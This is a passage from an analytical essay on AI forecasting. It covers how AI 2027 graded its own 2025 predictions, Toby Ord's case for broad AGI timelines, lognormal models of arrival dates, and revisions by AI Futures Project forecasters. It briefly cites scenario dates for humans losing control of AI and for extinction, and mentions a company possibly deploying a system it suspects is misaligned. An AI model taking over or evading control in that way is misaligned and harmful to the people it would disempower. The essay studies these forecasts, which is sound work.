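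*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Software engineering was the clearest technical miss. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario also put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the top American companies were within about two months of one another.

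In August the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. By then the scenario had reached a part called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The group saw no sign that this had happened, although its forecast that China's best models would be six months behind was about right. It said its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey it uses to measure attention showed no increase, but the group now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent to its members than a year earlier.

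They may be right about the survey, but it shows why grading your own predictions is risky. You decide which predictions count and how much, and you can find good reasons to doubt a bad result. In February the authors averaged their results by category and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75–84%, but they preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative. On time horizons, the pace was 104% of one version of their forecast and 66% of another. There are two versions because the graph they originally published contained an error. In August they stopped counting the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-Bench Verified, so some of the improvement may come from changing which predictions were counted.

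Some of these choices did not favor the authors, and they published a spreadsheet that lets anyone redo the calculations. One reader had assessed the scenario the previous November without giving a number. In retrospect, the reader would have scored it at 75–80%, but thought the lower official grade was fair.

Other published records have similar problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, so without a probability for each forecast it reveals little about calibration. An outside grader removes the author's bias but still has to use judgement. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027. It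 finds three on track and one clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

### Is technology easier to predict than society?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters have predicted AI technology better than its effects on society. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Other social effects were also hard to predict. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared, while few foresaw how many people would take up AI companions. Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is a similar case, since programs soon matched doctors at some narrow tasks but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

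The 2025 survey gives some support to this pattern. If we pool the intervals in the table above, about 81% of those for the five benchmarks contained the result, compared with only 65% of those for revenue and public concern. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because more than a hundred people missed the same revenue figure, which amounts to a single surprise. Epoch AI suggests that participants may have done worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

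The tournament is a strong counterexample, because the superforecasters' worst results in AI were on purely technical questions with answers that anyone could look up. They were also forecasting about three years ahead instead of one, and far fewer of them followed AI closely. *AI 2027* predicted OpenAI's revenue well but a coding benchmark badly. A narrower claim fits all of this evidence better, which is that people who follow AI closely are fairly good at predicting measured technical trends about a year ahead. Nobody has shown the same skill at predicting how governments and the public will react.

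### What the record implies for a forecast of catastrophe

Accuracy on short-range questions has so far not shown whose estimates of existential risk to trust, though the tournament's organisers hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and any of their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether progress on those tests will lead to AGI, or whether AGI will lead to disaster.

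A forecasting method can also score well overall and still be wrong about the most important question. The rule that always predicts no change did well in the tournament, but it would give a catastrophe zero probability, and that forecast would be scored as correct every year until a catastrophe happened.

The record is more useful for judging when AI might become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated technical progress more often than they have overestimated it, so the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s are a poor reason to dismiss an early date. But the boldest forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. If everything in *AI 2027* happened at 70–90% of the pace it describes, people would lose control of AI between spring 2028 and early 2029, and extinction would follow between early 2031 and late 2032. For extinction to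 happen by December 2031, the deadline for a five-year forecast made now, the pace would have to average at least 79% of the scenario's. The authors' August grade is not enough to tell whether it will. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has since doubled in speed suggests a faster pace, at least for the technical part.

Nobody has tested the rest of the story, which depends on officials, voters and rival governments. The two clearest errors in *AI 2027*'s predictions about society would have opposite effects on the risk. If the public pays less attention than *AI 2027* predicted, the risk rises because companies and governments face less pressure to be careful. A slower mobilisation by China would lower the risk, since an American company would have less reason to keep using a system that it suspects is misaligned.

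## Why are timeline distributions so wide?

Forecasts for AGI range from next year to the next century, and we can't yet tell from track records whose to trust. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than pick a side between short and long timelines.

### Disagreement between experts and within them

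Ord starts from the fact that clever, well-informed people still disagree about when AGI will arrive, even after years of argument. Anyone who is sure it will arrive within five years has to think that the experts who expect it in the 2040s have almost no chance of being right, and anyone sure of the 2040s has to think the same of Daniel Kokotajlo. But when two equally well-placed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from many fields, and no one person can judge everything they know.

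The experts' own ranges are wide too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave such AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord split the distribution by American presidential term, which puts 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Most people who heard "four years" would imagine three to five years. Ord thinks an official who understood the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

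Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is wider still. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval among them was at least 50 years wide.

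Some of this width comes from vague milestones. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. A reader of the essay objected that AI might be able to take over years before or after it had doubled the rate of progress. Ord agreed that the two could happen at different times, but he doubted that a precise milestone would help. A forecaster who predicts when AI will automate 99% of remote jobs has to worry about the last few jobs, and still has to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

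### Why late dates stretch further than early ones

Kokotajlo's interval began three years before his median and ended more than 20 years after it. Timelines nearly always extend further after the median than before it, partly because the arrival date can't be in the past. If the median is 12 years away, AI can arrive at most 12 years earlier than the median, but there is no limit to how much later it could arrive.

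Errors in estimating growth also widen the late side of the distribution more than the early side. Suppose AI needs 12 more tenfold increases in effective compute and gets one a year, so the wait is 12 years. Each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If AI needs only six increases and gets two a year, the wait is three years. If it needs 24 and gets one every two years, the wait is 48 years. The same size of error can therefore make the wait nine years shorter or 36 years longer than the original estimate.

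If advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, growth in the computing power and research staff used to develop it will probably slow, which would spread the remaining probability of its arrival over more years. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it might become less sure of its dates if they moved later, because of this slowdown. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice organisation that publishes research on AI, expects the slowdown around 2032, once AI has few chips and little electricity left to take from other industries.

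Forecasters also know less about those years. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's data on task length starts in 2019, so by that rule the trend is a useful guide only until about the early 2030s. The current approach to AI could also lack something that AGI needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named two limitations he found especially plausible: current AI does not keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more examples than they do. He thought developers might overcome both within a few years, but if they don't, AGI will require an invention whose timing nobody knows how to predict.

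### A distribution with Ord's numbers

When many independent uncertain factors multiply together, the result roughly follows a *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. For a median wait of 12 years, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(wait ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/12) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and σ sets the width. Ord gives a 20% chance to the first five years. A fifth of a bell curve lies below −0.84, so σ = ln(12/5)/0.84, or about 1.04. The middle 80% of the curve lies between −1.28 and 1.28, so

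80% interval = 12 × e^(±1.28 × 1.04), or about 3 to 45 years

The lower end matches Ord's, but his upper end is 100 years, so his distribution has an even fatter tail. He gives a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century, while the lognormal gives only 2%. Adding an 8% chance that the present approach fails and AI then takes more than a century would close the gap. This would move the median by less than a year and a half and lower the chance of arrival within five years only from 20% to 18%. People can therefore disagree strongly about the chance of a very long wait and still roughly agree about the next five years.

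They can also agree that a distribution should be wide and still disagree about the next five years, because the width doesn't determine the median. In this table, σ stays the same and only the median changes.

| Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 to 19 years | 50% |
| 12 years | 3 to 45 years | 20% |
| 25 years | 7 to 95 years | 6% |

Ord's argument for broad distributions is a good reason to avoid probabilities as extreme as 1% or 95%, but choosing between 6% and 50% still requires evidence about AI itself.

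### Why the date keeps moving away

Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecast and moves their probability to later ones. When the distribution is wide, this partly explains why AGI always seems to be the same number of years off, which people often mock. The following shows how the lognormal example changes if forecasters learn only that AGI has not arrived.

| Date | Median | Remaining wait | Chance within the next five years |
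|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Early 2038 | 12 years | 20% |
| March 2031 | Late 2041 | 10.6 years | 29% |
| March 2036 | Late 2047 | 11.7 years | 27% |
| March 2046 | 2060 | 14.4 years | 23% |

By 2031 the median has moved almost four years later. By 2046 the remaining wait is longer than it was at the start, because the fast routes to AI have all failed, leaving only the slow ones. These changes all follow from the original views of the forecaster, who could have published the whole table in 2026.

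A forecaster can think their median date will probably move later without thinking their current forecast is wrong. In 2026, this forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2038 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2031. The 50% will rise to 100% if AI arrives by 2031 and fall to 37.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%, which is the current forecast. The date will probably move a little later, but there is a smaller chance that it will move much earlier.

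Kokotajlo's record may be better than it looks, because most of the shift in his AGI forecast could have come from time passing without AGI. In December 2022 his median was 2027, about four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was December 2030, almost five years away. If his distribution had been as wide as the lognormal example, those three years without AGI would by themselves have moved his median to spring 2030.

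A receding date counts against a forecaster who thought a delay was unlikely. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AI within five years, another gives 20%, and the five years pass without it, anyone who had trusted them equally should now favour the cautious one by eight to one, because the cautious forecaster gave that outcome 80% and the confident one gave it 10%. Repeated misses are stronger evidence. A forecaster who names a new median date each time the last one passes has about a one-in-eight chance of missing three in a row, even if each forecast was well calibrated. The chance of missing five in a row is about one in 32, which makes bad luck a poor explanation.

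It also matters whether the forecaster can explain why the date moved. Anyone should expect a date to move as time passes or new data arrives. If it moves because someone found an error in the reasoning, the earlier range was too narrow, since it should have allowed for errors.

### Eight years of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full history of how its members' median dates for AGI have changed. The group defines AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

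| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project inferred the 2018 figure from a forecast Kokotajlo had made on Metaculus, and the other early figures also come from scattered statements. Still, the main pattern is clear. Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, a much larger change than the later swings. In 2021 he gave AGI roughly a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. That distribution was very wide, but it will still have given the right answer very little probability if AGI arrives before 2030.

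In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, and its date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. With Lifland's middle guesses, the old model gave January 2027 if longer tasks get progressively easier for AI, and September 2028 if they don't. The new one gave December 2031. Most of the change came from better modelling. The old model didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find or for the computing power that experiments need, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in measured time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift.

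One reader told the AI Futures Project that they trusted it less after the forecast moved from 2027 to 2031. That is a fair criticism of the old model, but less fair as a criticism of Lifland, who had suspected that the model contained mistakes and had put his own date later than its output.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time new evidence was the main cause, since coding agents had improved faster over the winter than either expected.

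Other forecasters shifted in the same directions. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Many people had hoped that models trained on mathematics and code would become equally good at messier work, such as booking a flight, but the models didn't. More than two-thirds of that generation's gain also came from longer thinking time, which companies could not afford to keep multiplying. By late July 2026, after a run of stronger coding agents, the forecast was November 2030. In February, 80,000 Hours judged that opinion was swinging more than the technology was, in both directions.

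### Were the stated ranges wide enough?

A forecaster's range has to cover whatever they might come to believe next year, so anyone with a wide range should expect their estimate to move within it. Swings of this size therefore don't show that the ranges were wrong. Kokotajlo's shift of a year and a half in April is small compared with an interval that ran from 2027 to after 2050.

The ranges that came straight out of the models did worse. The old model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, but within nine months, the new model of December 2025 put that chance at only 9%. Progress then outpaced the new model's forecast, and METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic surprised the model's makers. Varying a model's settings doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, so forecasters have to widen its range by hand.

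In August, less than three months before the surprise, the group had felt "somewhat more confident" after its three methods agreed, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder was then just over three years wide.

After METR's report, all the group's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do AI research without human colleagues, to arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been around 2030. But Lifland and colleagues gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which left at least a 35% chance that it would take longer.

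The lognormal example shows why a single report can change people's forecasts so much. If progress were twice as fast for the whole wait, every waiting time would halve, so the median would drop from 12 years to six and the chance of arrival within five years would rise from 20% to 43%. But METR studied only one company, and nobody knows how long the faster pace will last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the redacted report "is missing too much". It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article describes such a near date as an outlier and says most people who worry about these risks still think they are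 more likely a few years away than a few months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that dates should move earlier but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot.

### Does everyone's opinion deserve weight?

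Ord's argument is weakest where he treats the experts as equals. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no consensus, but it thinks most experts have not thought deeply about forecasting AGI, so it favors studying the question over averaging their answers. Superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmark results give this view some support. Someone who has examined an argument and found a mistake in it has no reason to give it half the weight just because a clever person believes it.

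But preferring one side does not make the range narrow. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 10%. Weighting them equally gives 35%. Trusting the first three times as much as the second gives 47.5%, and the reverse gives 22.5%. To be confident that AGI will or won't arrive in that time, a person has to be nearly certain which expert is right and also more confident than that expert is.

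Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, most of their evidence and an employer, but argument has not settled their disagreement, and their medians still differ by years. When a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that the two had not converged, one of the forecasters accepted that this was somewhat concerning and another said it was causing increasing angst. Individual opinions are not very firm either. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, a participant first placed themselves between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked their own numbers and decided they were close to Lifland, admitting that their views were not that stable on reflection.

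### Acting on a wide range

Some readers accepted Ord's broad distribution but not the advice he drew from it. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while specialists in AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

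One respondent argued that most people should concentrate on early arrival because fewer people are preparing for it, the world will be more like the one they can plan for now, and the danger is probably greater. If a year of work does five times as much good when AI comes early, a 20% chance of early arrival gives work aimed at it an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the same effort aimed at late arrival. The respondent also expected most of this work to remain useful if AI comes late. Another reader doubted that, because AI companies use the same belief in an early date to justify racing to the frontier.

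They also disagree about the odds. The respondent gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If a book would be too late once that happens, this chance halves its expected value.

People may respond to a range as wide as Ord's by doing nothing. An official who hears that experts consider both 2028 and 2060 credible may plan only for 2060. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until the events are under way, when only crude responses are left.

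The same uncertainty counts just as much against someone who is confident that AI will transform the world within five years. On Ord's figures, that person is ignoring an 80% chance that it will take longer, compared with the 20% chance the mayor ignores. Ord's 20% is only for AI that *could* take over, so the chance of a catastrophe within five years must be lower. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds none reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out. When a reader asked how to explain this to people who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.
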